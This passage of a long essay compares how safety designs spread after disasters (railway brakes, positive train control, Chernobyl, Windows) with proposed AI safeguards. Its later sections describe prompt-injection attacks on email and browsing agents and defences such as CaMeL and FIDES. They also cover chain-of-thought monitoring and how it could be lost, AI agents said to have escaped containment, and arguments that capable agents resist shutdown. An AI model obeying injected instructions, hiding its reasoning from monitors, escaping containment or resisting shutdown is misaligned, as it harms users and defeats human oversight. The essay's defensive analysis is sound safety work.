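Customers had to wait longer for the results. Windows Server 2003, released fifteen months after the memo, left the web server off by default in most editions. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a firewall for ordinary users to block unwanted network connections. That year Microsoft also began requiring security reviews during the development of its main products.

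Removing the web server from the default installation changed the structure of the system, because an attacker can't exploit a program that isn't installed. The firewall was an added safeguard. Microsoft kept writing Windows mostly in C and C++, which allow memory errors, so the deeper cause remained. The review also missed serious errors, including a memory error, present even in the new Windows Server 2003, that the Blaster worm exploited in August 2003. Memory errors still made up most of the vulnerabilities Microsoft was fixing in 2019. Gates could halt the work of thousands of programmers within weeks, but no one could quickly replace the code they had already written.

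### Similar conditions in AI development

Two papers from 2026 argue that AI developers have organisational problems like those that preceded past disasters. Barkett and colleagues take four from earlier research:

- production pressure, which forces people who urge caution to prove that a system is unsafe;
- false assurance from past success;
- structural secrecy, in which the division of work and the chain of reporting keep warnings from the people who could act on them;
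- erosion of independent oversight.

They illustrate these with *Challenger*, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 737 MAX, and then look for them in AI companies. Their evidence on AI companies is public material, such as statements by safety researchers who resigned, the companies' own safety policies, and OpenAI's report on an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents under test escaped containment and broke into another company's systems. They have nothing like the internal memos that the Rogers Commission obtained. They concede that the same facts would fit companies that are learning under difficult conditions, and that "consistency is not proof". To distinguish the two explanations, they propose checking whether changes to companies' safety policies follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or moves by competitors, which would suggest eroding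 standards.

Kroll and colleagues draw six lessons from published research on accidents, including the dangers of constant haste, suppressing bad news, and assuming that safe components make a safe system. They pair these lessons with cases from technology companies. In one case, a hospital algorithm estimated how ill patients were from their past medical costs. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because hospitals had spent less on them. Its developers had worried about bias but did not see that their choice of measure would cause it. Kroll and colleagues focus on harm from systems already in use and reject the focus on hypothetical future AI, so their paper offers little direct evidence about the most advanced developers.

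Both papers argue that people who raise concerns should have real influence over decisions. Kroll and colleagues describe how, at Google, engineers responsible for keeping services running agree in advance how much failure is acceptable. If a service exceeds the limit, the company delays new features. Managers can overrule the engineers, but the process makes this deliberately difficult. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this works partly because failures hurt the company itself. When the harm falls on other people, the company has less reason to accept such a limit, just as a carmaker that receives only a small share of an airbag's benefit has less reason to fit one.

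Barkett and colleagues chose their three disasters because investigators had documented them well. That is a sensible way to study how a failure develops, but it cannot show how many organisations have the same problems and never have a disaster. There may be many, since a review of 33 studies cited in the paper found normalization of deviance in every industry it examined, including aviation, rail and health care.

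The Navy is a more direct comparison. Audits and reviews of SUBSAFE in the mid-1980s found what Sullivan calls "an unacceptable level of complacency fostered by past success". People had begun to treat its standards as goals instead of requirements. NASA had much the same problem in those years, yet no certified submarine sank. The Navy had ordered an evaluation in 1984 and set up an independent safety office in September 1985, four months before *Challenger*, although the accident made the effort more urgent.

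A warning sign is less useful the more common it is among organisations that stay safe. Suppose that 1 organisation in 100 will have a disaster in the next ten years, and that 90 percent of those that do will have shown the four problems beforehand. If only 10 percent of the safe organisations also show them, finding the problems raises the estimated risk from 1 percent to about 8 percent. If 60 percent do, the estimate rises only to about 1.5 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for AI companies. The Navy's experience suggests that auditors should also ask how quickly an organisation finds and corrects such problems, though this is a single case and the Navy was describing itself.

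### Drawbacks of central control

A central authority can spread a bad design as quickly as a good one. When NASA chose a booster contractor for the shuttle in 1973, its evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four on design, development and verification. The officials who made the final choice preferred Thiokol because it was cheapest, and they considered its technical weaknesses easy to correct. Every shuttle then flew with the same kind of booster joint. According to Kroll and colleagues, the Soviet Politburo demanded that the nuclear industry build reactors faster, and the industry overlooked hazards and design flaws in the years before the Chernobyl disaster. The Soviet Union had no competing reactor builder that was free to work more slowly.

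Central control can also suppress a good design. After Marshall's managers left Ray's recommendation unanswered, nobody else could build the joint he wanted. American railroads were less vulnerable to this because western lines, some under common ownership, could start using air brakes on freight trains while most other companies waited.

SUBSAFE reduces these risks somewhat. It covers only what keeps water out and lets a submarine resurface, so a mistake in its rules affects a limited part of the boat. Officials must discuss and resolve dissenting opinions before they certify a vessel, and the Navy changed the rules 37 times in the first eleven years. Microsoft had no comparable check on Gates. His order improved security throughout Windows, but the earlier decision to install the web server by default had also reached every new copy of Windows 2000 Server, and Code Red exploited that web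 server.

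## What accidents and other crises set in motion

When *Challenger* broke apart, Thiokol was already working on a new booster joint, and NASA was still flying with the old one. In cases like this, engineers learn little new from the crisis, but it draws the attention of people who had never heard of the hazard and makes the existing design harder to defend. It also puts legislators under pressure to act before the public loses interest.

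### Focusing events and policy windows

The political scientist John Kingdon introduced the term "focusing event" in 1984, in a book about how issues reach the US government's agenda. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, summarise his theory. Kingdon described three "streams" of activity that run largely independently of one another:

- problems that compete for policymakers' attention;
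- policies that people have worked out and put forward as solutions;
- politics, which includes the parties in power, the wishes of interest groups and what elected officials believe the public wants.

A policy window is a short period in which advocates can bring together a problem, a solution and political support. A disaster can supply the problem, but a law is unlikely to follow unless a solution is ready and enough politicians want it.

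In *After Disaster*, Thomas Birkland examined earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defined "focusing event" more narrowly. His focusing events are sudden and fairly rare. They cause harm, or reveal that greater harm is possible, and they affect a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of them at almost the same time.

This last condition helps explain why opponents of change lose ground. According to a summary of Birkland's work on MIT OpenCourseWare, an industry that hears of a problem first can prepare its own account of it, but a sudden event leaves it little time. More attention also tends to bring more criticism of existing policy, and groups that want change find it easier to mobilise supporters. After the *Exxon Valdez* tanker spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, for example, Congress ended a long deadlock and passed the Oil Pollution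 Act of 1990.

Opponents of a policy change can regain ground after a disaster if they slow the process down. In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) writes that advocates try to attach a solution they already favour to the new problem while people are alarmed, and opponents try to postpone the decision until people start to think about the costs. He also cautions that an event can break a deadlock or speed up an existing trend but does not create a policy by itself.

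Birkland calls such disasters "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance how much attention they will attract. This makes the theory better at explaining past changes than at predicting new ones. He has usually looked for effects in the two years after an event, and by that standard nobody can judge the effects of the 2026 AI incidents until 2028.

### Positive train control

Positive train control (PTC) automatically slows or stops a train when its engineer makes certain mistakes, such as passing a red signal, going too fast or entering track where people are working. A computer on the locomotive compares the train's position and speed with the limits ahead and calculates the distance it needs to stop. Most systems warn the engineer first and apply the brakes if the engineer doesn't respond.

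Simpler devices for stopping trains existed long before positive train control. In 1922, regulators ordered 49 railroads to install them on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Positive Train Control (PTC)*. From 1947, trains could run at 80 miles per hour or more only on lines with such devices or with signals displayed in the cab. A railroad could avoid the expense by keeping its trains below that speed.

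In 1969 a train near Darien, Connecticut, failed to wait for another to pass, and the two collided. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents but cannot make rules. In 1970 it asked the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which can, to study whether to require automatic control at places where passenger trains have to meet other trains. The FRA did not require PTC generally for another four decades:

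| Year | Event | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Darien collision | The NTSB recommends a study |
| 1983 | Work begins on radio-based train control | The systems work, but the industry considers them too expensive to use nationwide |
| 1996 | Collision near Silver Spring, Maryland, kills 11 | The NTSB asks for a requirement on all passenger lines; the FRA wants cheaper technology first |
| 2005 | A collision releases chlorine gas, which kills nine | The accident contributes to a 2007 bill to require PTC in some circumstances |
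| 2008 | Chatsworth collision kills 25 | The bill becomes law 34 days later |

After Silver Spring, the FRA pointed to a problem that had also arisen with freight brakes. Passenger railroads often run on track that freight companies own or mainly use, so they could not make their lines much safer unless the freight companies also invested. The FRA also worried that the expense would force passenger railroads to cut services, and that passengers would switch to more dangerous forms of transport.

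On 12 September 2008, a Metrolink commuter train passed a red signal in the Chatsworth district of Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25 people and injuring more than 100. The engineer had been texting. *Off track on safer trains*, a Los Angeles Times article by NTSB member Robert Sumwalt, reports that the engineer sent 21 messages and received 22 while responsible for the train that day. The line had no automatic system to stop the train, reportedly in part because Metrolink would have had to pay to equip freight locomotives as well.

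President George W. Bush signed the Rail Safety Improvement Act on 16 October. It required PTC by the end of 2015 on main lines that carried passengers or certain poisonous materials. Congress could act quickly because it already had a bill, and the NTSB had been recommending automatic train control for 38 years. Chatsworth illustrates Birkland's point that an event can speed up a change already under way.

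The railroads finished implementing PTC at the end of 2020, 51 years after the first accident in 1969. The mandate came in 2008, after 39 years, and completion took another 12. Counting from 1969 overstates the delay, however, because nobody had a workable version of modern PTC then. The mandate came about 25 years after the radio-based systems of 1983.

The NTSB (2021) counts 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, from Darien to a collision at Carey, Ohio, in 2019. These accidents killed 305 people and injured 6,883, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. That is about six deaths a year, and Chatsworth accounted for roughly 8 percent of the deaths. Far more people die while trespassing on American railways or at level crossings, and PTC was not designed to prevent those deaths.

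These numbers make it hard to call the whole delay a mistake. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the agency that audits government programmes for Congress, gives the FRA's estimate that PTC would cost $13.2 billion, almost twenty times its safety benefits of $674 million. In the adopter's calculation, *p* × *B* was smaller than *C*, so the change did not seem worthwhile even for society as a whole. GAO doubted the precision of both figures but agreed that the cost probably exceeded the benefits.

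The estimate left out possible commercial gains, which the FRA considered too uncertain to count. Sumwalt raised a different objection, that people had also called earlier NTSB recommendations too expensive, including a collision-avoidance system for airliners that went on to prevent many crashes. This is a good reason to distrust early cost estimates, though it would take a very large error to close a twentyfold gap. A disaster can lead people to adopt a design that regulators had rejected on cost, and whether that is an improvement depends on how far one trusts the calculation.

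### Why the railroads missed the deadline

When Congress set a deadline for PTC, many of the system's more than 20 major components had not yet been developed. In 2013 most freight railroads still did not expect a final version of the central computer system until 2014. They also had to equip 18,000 locomotives and install 38,000 trackside units. By the end of 2012, with more than half the time gone, they had installed about a third of the trackside units and fully equipped less than 1 percent of the locomotives.

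The railroads then had to make the parts work together. Some components behaved differently on the track than in the laboratory, so engineers had to find and fix each fault, then test again. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, had taken five years to go from a 1996 demonstration in Michigan to regular service.

Different companies' systems also had to be compatible, because their trains use one another's track. Commuter railroads generally had to wait for the freight companies or Amtrak to equip the lines they shared. Progressive Railroading's *GAO* (2019), a trade magazine article, reports that much of this work was still unfinished eleven years after the law.

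The government created some of the obstacles. Commuter railroads had trouble obtaining radio frequencies, especially in large cities. The agency that regulates radio asked railroads to stop building some antenna towers while it decided how to handle environmental reviews and consultation with Native American tribes. The FRA had ten specialists and one supervisor to approve the safety plans of 37 railroads, and expected each review to take six to nine months. If all the plans had arrived together and each specialist had handled one at a time, the reviews would have taken two to three years.

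The industry also challenged the FRA's rule in court and lobbied for more time, and a change to the rule removed about 10,000 of the original 70,000 miles. But unwillingness did not cause all of the delay. Of the four largest freight railroads, only BNSF expected to meet the 2015 deadline, and it credited the extensive work it had done on PTC before the law passed.

In October 2015 Congress moved the deadline to the end of 2018, with up to two more years for railroads that had installed all the equipment and obtained their radio frequencies by then. Two more fatal accidents, in Washington State in December 2017 and South Carolina in February 2018, happened on lines where PTC was not yet working. PTC ultimately cost roughly $15 billion for about 58,000 miles of track, according to Funk (2023), in *Norfolk Southern’s fiery Ohio derailment made railroad safety an issue*. That comes to about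 $260,000 a mile.

The deadline also affected the design. Railroads could have changed the architecture by building PTC as a standalone system, which moves the information from trackside signals into the locomotive and makes the signals unnecessary. Almost all of them chose an overlay instead, an add-on safeguard that leaves the old signals in place. They told GAO that an overlay gave them a better chance of finishing on time. It also let trains continue under the old signals if PTC failed.

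But the overlay brought little or no commercial benefit. The FRA thought a more advanced system, which tracks every train continuously and helps dispatchers plan their movements, could eventually be worth $4 billion a year to the railroads. In 2018, no American railroad covered by the law was installing one, because of the extra cost and the deadline. A less urgent law might have produced a better system, but it might also have produced none, since the industry had already spent 25 years on PTC without adopting it widely.

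### The Armagh collision of 1889

On 12 June 1889 an excursion train carrying about 940 people, many of them Sunday school children, stalled on a steep climb near Armagh in Ireland. The crew decided to divide the train and take the front part ahead. According to Sinton Family Trees, a genealogy site that reproduces the official accident report, the train had a non-automatic vacuum brake, which worked in the opposite way to Westinghouse's automatic brake. The driver applied it by creating a vacuum, so disconnecting the rear ten vehicles released their brakes.

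Only a hand brake and some stones under the wheels then held the rear part of the train. The front part rolled back slightly as it started and pushed the rear part over the stones. The rear vehicles ran about a mile and a half downhill into another passenger train, and 80 people died. General Hutchinson, the government inspector, concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the disaster. He had criticised the same company's brake after a similar collision in 1878. In Hansard's *Great Northern of Ireland Railway Company*, part of the official record of Parliament, the responsible minister, Sir Michael Hicks Beach, confirmed that the company had kept using that brake for the eleven years since.

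Parliament passed the Regulation of Railways Act on 30 August 1889, 79 days after the collision. The act let the Board of Trade, the government department responsible for railways, order companies to fit automatic brakes on passenger trains and to adopt two safer signalling practices. Each order set its own time limit, according to the text of the act quoted in Festipedia's *Regulation of Railways Act, 1889*.

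The American law actually came sooner after its accident than the British one. The important difference was how much of the new equipment was already in use:

| | Automatic brakes in Britain | Positive train control |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier official warning | 1878 | 1970 |
| Deaths in the accident | 80 | 25 |
| Time from accident to law | 79 days | 34 days |
| State of the technology | Five suitable brakes in regular use | Many components still undeveloped |
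| Deadline | Set separately for each company | The same for every railroad, then extended |

During the debate in the House of Lords, a supporter of the bill said that five existing brakes met all its conditions. About 60 percent of passenger vehicles in England already had automatic brakes, though in all of Ireland only one engine and six vehicles did. Parliament was mostly asking slow companies to buy what others had used for years. The law described what a brake had to do, so Parliament did not need to choose one. The law also covered only passenger trains, which were easier to convert than freight trains, as they had been in the United States.

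Hicks Beach also gave up part of his plan. His first bill included better couplings, so that workers would not have to step between wagons, and bridges to replace some level crossings. He told the Commons that it had met "very large and persistent opposition", and replaced it with a narrower bill that let the Board of Trade order safer brakes for passengers but left out the safer couplings for workers.

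The British response looks slower when measured from the first warning. In 1880 an inspector complained that the Board of Trade had been asking for more braking power for over 20 years, so the law took about 30 years, not much less than the 39 for PTC. The act did not bring new brakes at once. In August 1890, almost a year after the act, the Board of Trade had still not issued a brake order to the company that ran the Armagh train, although the company had promised to comply.

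### Chernobyl and safer reactors

*From Model Training to Model Raising* (Aydin, Cyron and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of nuclear power to argue that AI developers should teach models human values from the start of training, instead of correcting them afterwards. According to the paper, engineers first built reactors with inherent weaknesses and then added safety devices. It says disasters such as Chernobyl showed that this was not enough and "triggered massive research on reactor architectures that were safe by design". The paper cites no source for this history, and the dates support only part of it.

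The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986 was an RBMK, a Soviet type with two serious faults. The nuclear reaction could speed up when the cooling water turned to steam. The control rods also had graphite sections at the bottom, so inserting the rods to shut the reactor down could briefly increase the power in part of the core. Engineers had seen this second effect in 1983, during tests of another RBMK at Ignalina in Lithuania, but nobody had changed the rods. The emergency shutdown at Chernobyl probably helped cause the final surge of power.

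Retrofits began within months of the Chernobyl accident. Operators of the remaining RBMKs kept more control rods in the core and added about 80 fixed absorbers, which capture the neutrons that sustain the reaction. They used slightly richer fuel to compensate. Engineers also redesigned the rods and cut the time needed to insert them fully from about 18 seconds to 12. Most of the urgent changes were complete by about 1991. Several made the reaction itself less sensitive to steam, rather than only adding devices.

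These changes allowed the old design to stay in use. The other three reactors at Chernobyl returned to service, and the last one ran until December 2000. Russia was still operating several RBMKs in the mid-2020s, nearly 40 years after the accident.

Reactors with passive safety, which developed separately and much more slowly, cool their fuel in an emergency through gravity, natural circulation and similar effects instead of powered pumps. The idea predated the Chernobyl disaster, and the Swedish company ASEA-Atom was working on one such reactor, PIUS, by about 1980. On 3 April 1986, 23 days before the Chernobyl explosion, American engineers in Idaho disabled the automatic shutdown of a small experimental reactor, EBR-II, and turned off its main cooling pumps. The reaction died down without damaging the fuel.

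Passively cooled reactors took decades to reach commercial use. Westinghouse, an American reactor manufacturer, began developing the passively cooled AP600 in the 1980s. US regulators certified the design in 1999, but nobody built one. The regulators certified a larger version, the AP1000, in 2006, and the first began commercial operation at Sanmen in China in September 2018, about 32 years after Chernobyl and nearly 40 after the early work on PIUS.

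Chernobyl may well have increased funding for research on safer reactors, but it did not start that research. The Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had already given American companies a reason to look for simpler designs. In most reactors outside the Soviet Union, steam slows the reaction, so their owners did not have the RBMK's most urgent problem. Chernobyl may even have delayed new designs by making nuclear power less popular. Italians voted against it in a referendum the following year, and manufacturers have fewer chances to introduce new designs when they sell fewer reactors.

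"Safe by design" also overstates what followed. In Hendershot's terms, the AP1000's emergency cooling is a passive protection, because the fuel still produces dangerous heat after a shutdown and something has to remove it. The nuclear case gives Aydin and colleagues some support on the weakness of added safety devices. It gives them little support for the idea that a disaster quickly brings a new architecture into use, because the quick response after Chernobyl, as after Chatsworth, was to modify existing systems.

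### Crises that change little

Most disasters do not lead to a safer design. The Darien accident led to a request for a study, and most of the other accidents on the NTSB's list led to less. DeLeo and colleagues cite research suggesting that a single event seldom creates an opportunity to change policy, and that experience with a problem usually has to accumulate first. In the United States, school shootings attract enormous attention but often lead to no change in policy, because the two sides disagree about the cause and each promotes its own solution. A new law does not prove that policymakers have learned from an event, since some laws only give more money to existing programmes.

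Even a strong response can be aimed too narrowly at the last crisis. After the attacks of September 2001, the US government concentrated on terrorism and paid less attention to natural hazards. The Scholars Strategy Network profile *Thomas A. Birkland* summarises his 2008 article, which attributes the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 partly to this shift.

PTC has a similar limitation. In February 2023 a freight train carrying hazardous materials derailed and caught fire in eastern Ohio, probably because a wheel bearing overheated, which PTC is not meant to detect. Later that year the NTSB also found gaps in PTC's intended functions. For example, it has difficulty preventing rear-end collisions because it does not track where the back of a train is. A safety system can also be installed but switched off. When a speeding train crashed in Spain in 2013 and killed 79 people,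 investigators found that its train control was off because part of it had not been working properly.

Some safer designs spread without any disaster. Volvo introduced the three-point belt as an ordinary product improvement, and Google moved Android to memory-safe languages because vulnerabilities kept turning up, none of them a national crisis. Amtrak installed an early form of PTC on its busiest route while preparing the route for faster trains, although the FRA had ordered the installation. CSX, another large freight railroad, began developing a version in 1999.

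Such early work can determine how much a later crisis achieves. BNSF's preparation put it ahead of its competitors when the mandate came, and some British companies had already fitted automatic brakes, so Parliament had an existing technology to require. Early work helped CSX less, and the company still missed the 2015 deadline. But the cases suggest that when a policy window opens, a proposal needs both a good argument and a version that somebody is already using, because a law can pass in weeks, which is too little time to develop missing technology.

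## Safer AI designs that have been proposed and how far they have been adopted

By late 2026 researchers had proposed many safer designs for AI, but few were as ready for general use as the automatic brakes that Parliament required in 1889. Four proposals show how much the designs vary. One rearranges the software around a model so that text from strangers cannot direct its actions. Another aims to keep models reasoning in text that people can read, as many already do. A third, from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is to build an AI system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals. The fourth is to change what a model learns at the start of its training, either to give it better values or to keep dangerous knowledge out of it.

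### Separating an agent's decisions from untrusted text

An AI agent that handles email has to read messages from strangers. Its language model receives the user's request and those messages as one continuous text, and no known method makes it reliably follow the user's instructions while ignoring any in the messages. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by sending a message that contains an instruction, such as to forward the user's private emails.

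Developers can train models to resist such instructions or add a filter that looks for them. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that a filter that catches 99 percent of attacks is a failure, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

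Two years earlier, Willison (2023) had suggested a structural alternative in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, which divides the work between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives text from outside. The quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. Ordinary software passes information between them. When the quarantined model summarises an email, for example, the software stores the summary under a name such as VAR2, and the privileged model can tell the software to display VAR2 without reading the contents. Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It would be complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and a single programming mistake could let untrusted text through to the privileged model.

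It also had a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in a March 2025 paper, "Defeating Prompt Injections by Design". The quarantined model cannot use tools, but an attacker can still trick it into giving a wrong answer, such as the attacker's email address instead of Bob's. The privileged model would then send Bob's document to the attacker. The researchers' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and tracks where every piece of information came from.

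Suppose a user asks CaMeL to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, has the quarantined model find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line. It fetches the email and labels the contents as untrusted.
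3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. The software accepts only text in the form of an email address, and labels it untrusted as well, because it came from an untrusted email.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks its rule for outgoing mail, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings already list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the software asks the user to approve it.

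If the email contains an instruction to delete the whole inbox, nothing happens, because the program has no step for deleting and the quarantined model cannot add one. If the email causes the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, the software stops at step 4. The user then has to notice that the address is wrong, and people who see many approval requests tend to approve them without checking. CaMeL's designers acknowledge this problem, and also that someone has to write and update the rules.

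### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in simulated email, banking, travel and workplace-chat programs. In the revised version of their paper, it solved 77 percent of the tasks, compared with 84 percent for the same kind of agent without the defence, which is a fairly small loss of performance for a safer design.

Later tests by other groups were less favourable. In *CaMeLoT*, Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on the same 97 tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, without any attacks, and it completed 49. They did not test the model without CaMeL, so the result does not show how many more tasks it would have completed without the defence. At least 22 tasks failed because the model's plan did not do what the user wanted, and a stronger model would probably have fewer of these failures. CaMeL also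 blocked at least 17 plans for breaking its security rules, although there were no attacks. In a product, the user could have approved some of these plans.

AgentDojo also suits CaMeL unusually well. The privileged model has to write its whole program before the agent reads the email or web page, so CaMeL does badly when the next step depends on what the agent finds there. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 new tasks that all require this, and each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first.

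| Defence, tested on the new tasks | Tasks solved without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-4o) | 53% | 38% |
| CaMeL (GPT-4o) | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT (GPT-4o) | 30% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 55% | 9% |

DRIFT also starts from a plan but can revise it. Meta SecAlign is a separate model trained to ignore instructions in outside data. CaMeL scored zero with all four models that Li and colleagues report in detail.

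Given how the tasks were chosen, a score of zero is close to what one would expect, and few people do only such tasks at work. If CaMeL solves 77 percent of the tasks an agent can plan in advance and none of the others, and 30 percent of a user's tasks need replanning, it solves about 54 percent overall (0.7 × 77). Whether a company can accept CaMeL therefore depends heavily on what its customers use agents for. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents* (2025) applies similar designs to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants to general programming agents, and concludes that they can provide meaningful security without restricting the agents too much.

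Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking are harder to protect, because they normally look again before every click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with branches for everything the screen might show, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. These plans averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about 4 branches for AgentDojo tasks. On OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer tasks, this design kept up to 57 percent of the performance of leading models. It improved the performance of some smaller models by up to 19 percent, perhaps because a careful plan helps a weak model more than the plan's restrictions hurt it.

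### Chrome and Microsoft's Agent Framework

Google has built part of the idea into Chrome. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a "User Alignment Critic", a separate model that checks each action the browser's agent proposes and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. The critic receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a malicious page cannot pass instructions to it directly. Google Cloud also lists the critic among the protections for Chrome's automatic browsing.

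Parker says that the two-model pattern and CaMeL partly inspired this design, but in Chrome the model shielded from outside text only reviews the plan, whereas in CaMeL it makes the plan. Chrome's planning model still reads web pages, and Parker calls it "inherently vulnerable". The critic is therefore an add-on safeguard. Because the agent can still respond to what it finds, Chrome avoids the worst of the loss that Li and colleagues measured, but it gives up CaMeL's guarantee that outside text cannot add a step to the plan. Chrome also has a more structural protection that limits the agent to websites relevant to the task, though Google began with a simplified version.

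Microsoft has gone further, but only for developers who choose to use it. Its researchers developed FIDES, which labels information as CaMeL does but lets the agent decide on one action at a time. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a "modest loss in utility" on AgentDojo. In May 2026 Microsoft added FIDES as an experimental feature to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. The company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sorts bug reports from the public, one of which contains a hidden instruction to read a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment. Even if the model obeys and reads the file, FIDES labels the contents private and blocks the comment unless a person approves it. By default FIDES also hides untrusted text from the main model and sends it to a separate, quarantined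 model, as Willison suggested.

Microsoft acknowledges that FIDES treats a source of information as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. It also says that once the main model has read something untrusted, FIDES treats everything the model does afterwards as untrusted, which can block harmless actions. According to Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents*, the company has also built prototypes with the command-line version of its programming assistant, GitHub Copilot.

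Willison's proposal took just over three years to become an option in a major company's toolkit. That is only the first row of the seat-belt table, and Microsoft wrote in 2026 that most agents in use still relied on a warning in their instructions or a hand-written list of permitted actions. Licence fees cannot explain this, since Google has published CaMeL's code. Willison himself did not recommend his original design warmly, and it had a gap that Google DeepMind's researchers pointed out and closed only in 2025. Since then, the larger obstacles have probably been the loss of usefulness on open-ended tasks and the work of writing rules and labels.

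### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Many current models work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A second AI system can read this text and alert people if the model seems to be planning something harmful. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and several other organisations asked developers to try to preserve this way of monitoring models. Their paper, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), describes it as a fragile opportunity that depends partly on how models happen to work at present.

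Nearly all leading models at the time used an architecture called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed series of layers, and it can get from a later layer back to an earlier one only as a token that the model has written and then reads. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each of which can do one step of reasoning, and a problem needs 1,000 steps in sequence. The model has to go through its layers at least ten times and write at least nine tokens in between. People can usually understand what the model writes, because it learned to write from human text.

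Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that reading a model's written reasoning can miss things, because some reasoning can stay inside the model's layers and some harmful actions need little reasoning. Still, models that exploited flaws in their training tasks have often stated their intention openly, and reading their reasoning has also helped researchers find mistakes in tests.

Researchers have built experimental models that do not need to write their reasoning down. Instead of a token, these models feed their internal state, a long list of numbers, back into themselves. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, and the internal state can carry far more. The approach might therefore make reasoning faster or better, but it would also leave a monitor with little or nothing to read.

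Readable reasoning is a safer design that is already in use, so the danger is that developers will abandon it, as many carmakers temporarily abandoned three-point seat belts for automatic two-point ones. This change could happen faster, because customers mostly care about the answer and little of the software they have built around a model would stop working if its reasoning became unreadable. Developers have been slow to adopt a way of noticing and preventing the loss.

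A new architecture is not the only threat. Korbak and colleagues also name several pressures from training:

- Reinforcement learning, in which a model's higher-scoring attempts become more likely, usually rewards correct answers, whether or not people can follow the reasoning. With enough of it, the text may drift away from ordinary English.
- Developers sometimes score the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite. It may then reflect less accurately how the model reached its answer.
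- Training the final answers to look good can change the reasoning as well, because the same parts of the model produce both.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the direct form of this pressure. When it introduced its first reasoning model in September 2024, it said it could not train the chain of thought to follow company policy or please users if it wanted to rely on that reasoning for monitoring. It also says it hides the chain of thought from the automated graders that score a model's attempts, so they cannot reward reasoning for looking good. These precautions do not address the other pressures, and they did not prevent a decline in monitorability, which OpenAI reported in its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

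Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to publish such results. They wanted developers to measure monitorability, report it with every model release, and consider it in decisions about training and release. For instance, a developer could go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training. But they did not propose a minimum, and said it was unclear how much monitorability is enough. They also warned against an absolute commitment to preserving it, because some kinds of training that make reasoning harder to monitor might make models much safer.

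Measurement has become easier since. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes giving any capable language model a standard set of instructions for grading legibility, which is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. The method needs few resources, but good grades do not prove that a monitor would catch misbehaviour.

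Developers that keep reasoning readable give up whatever performance they could gain from other architectures or training methods, and there is no agreed estimate of how much that is. If it is a lot, the voluntary practice will come under pressure, because companies that follow it could fall behind competitors that don't. AI developers have no limit for readability comparable to the Master Car-Builders' limit on brake shocks, which would be a useful precedent.

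### Scientist AI

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose changing the purpose of the system as well as its structure. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that companies are wrong to concentrate on agents that can do almost any human task. Nobody knows how to specify a goal for such an agent without leaving loopholes, and an agent can also learn a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it later. An agent is more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if nobody switches it off and if it controls more resources. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect sufficiently capable agents to resist human control even when their goals look harmless. They accept that nobody can say how likely a catastrophe is, but appeal to the precautionary principle, which says that people should avoid experiments that could have extremely severe outcomes until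 they understand the risk.

A "Scientist AI" would explain the world without trying to change it. It has two parts. The world model produces theories that might explain the available data, and an inference machine uses the theories to answer questions. Each answer comes with a probability that takes all the theories into account:

*P*(answer) = sum over all theories of *P*(theory, given the data) × *P*(answer, if the theory is true)

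Suppose the data make it 70 percent likely that a drug is safe and 30 percent likely that it is harmful. A new trial has a 95 percent chance of finding no problems if the drug is safe and a 40 percent chance if it is harmful. The system would estimate the overall chance of finding no problems at about 79 percent (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4). A system that adopted only the likelier theory would estimate 95 percent, which is overconfident.

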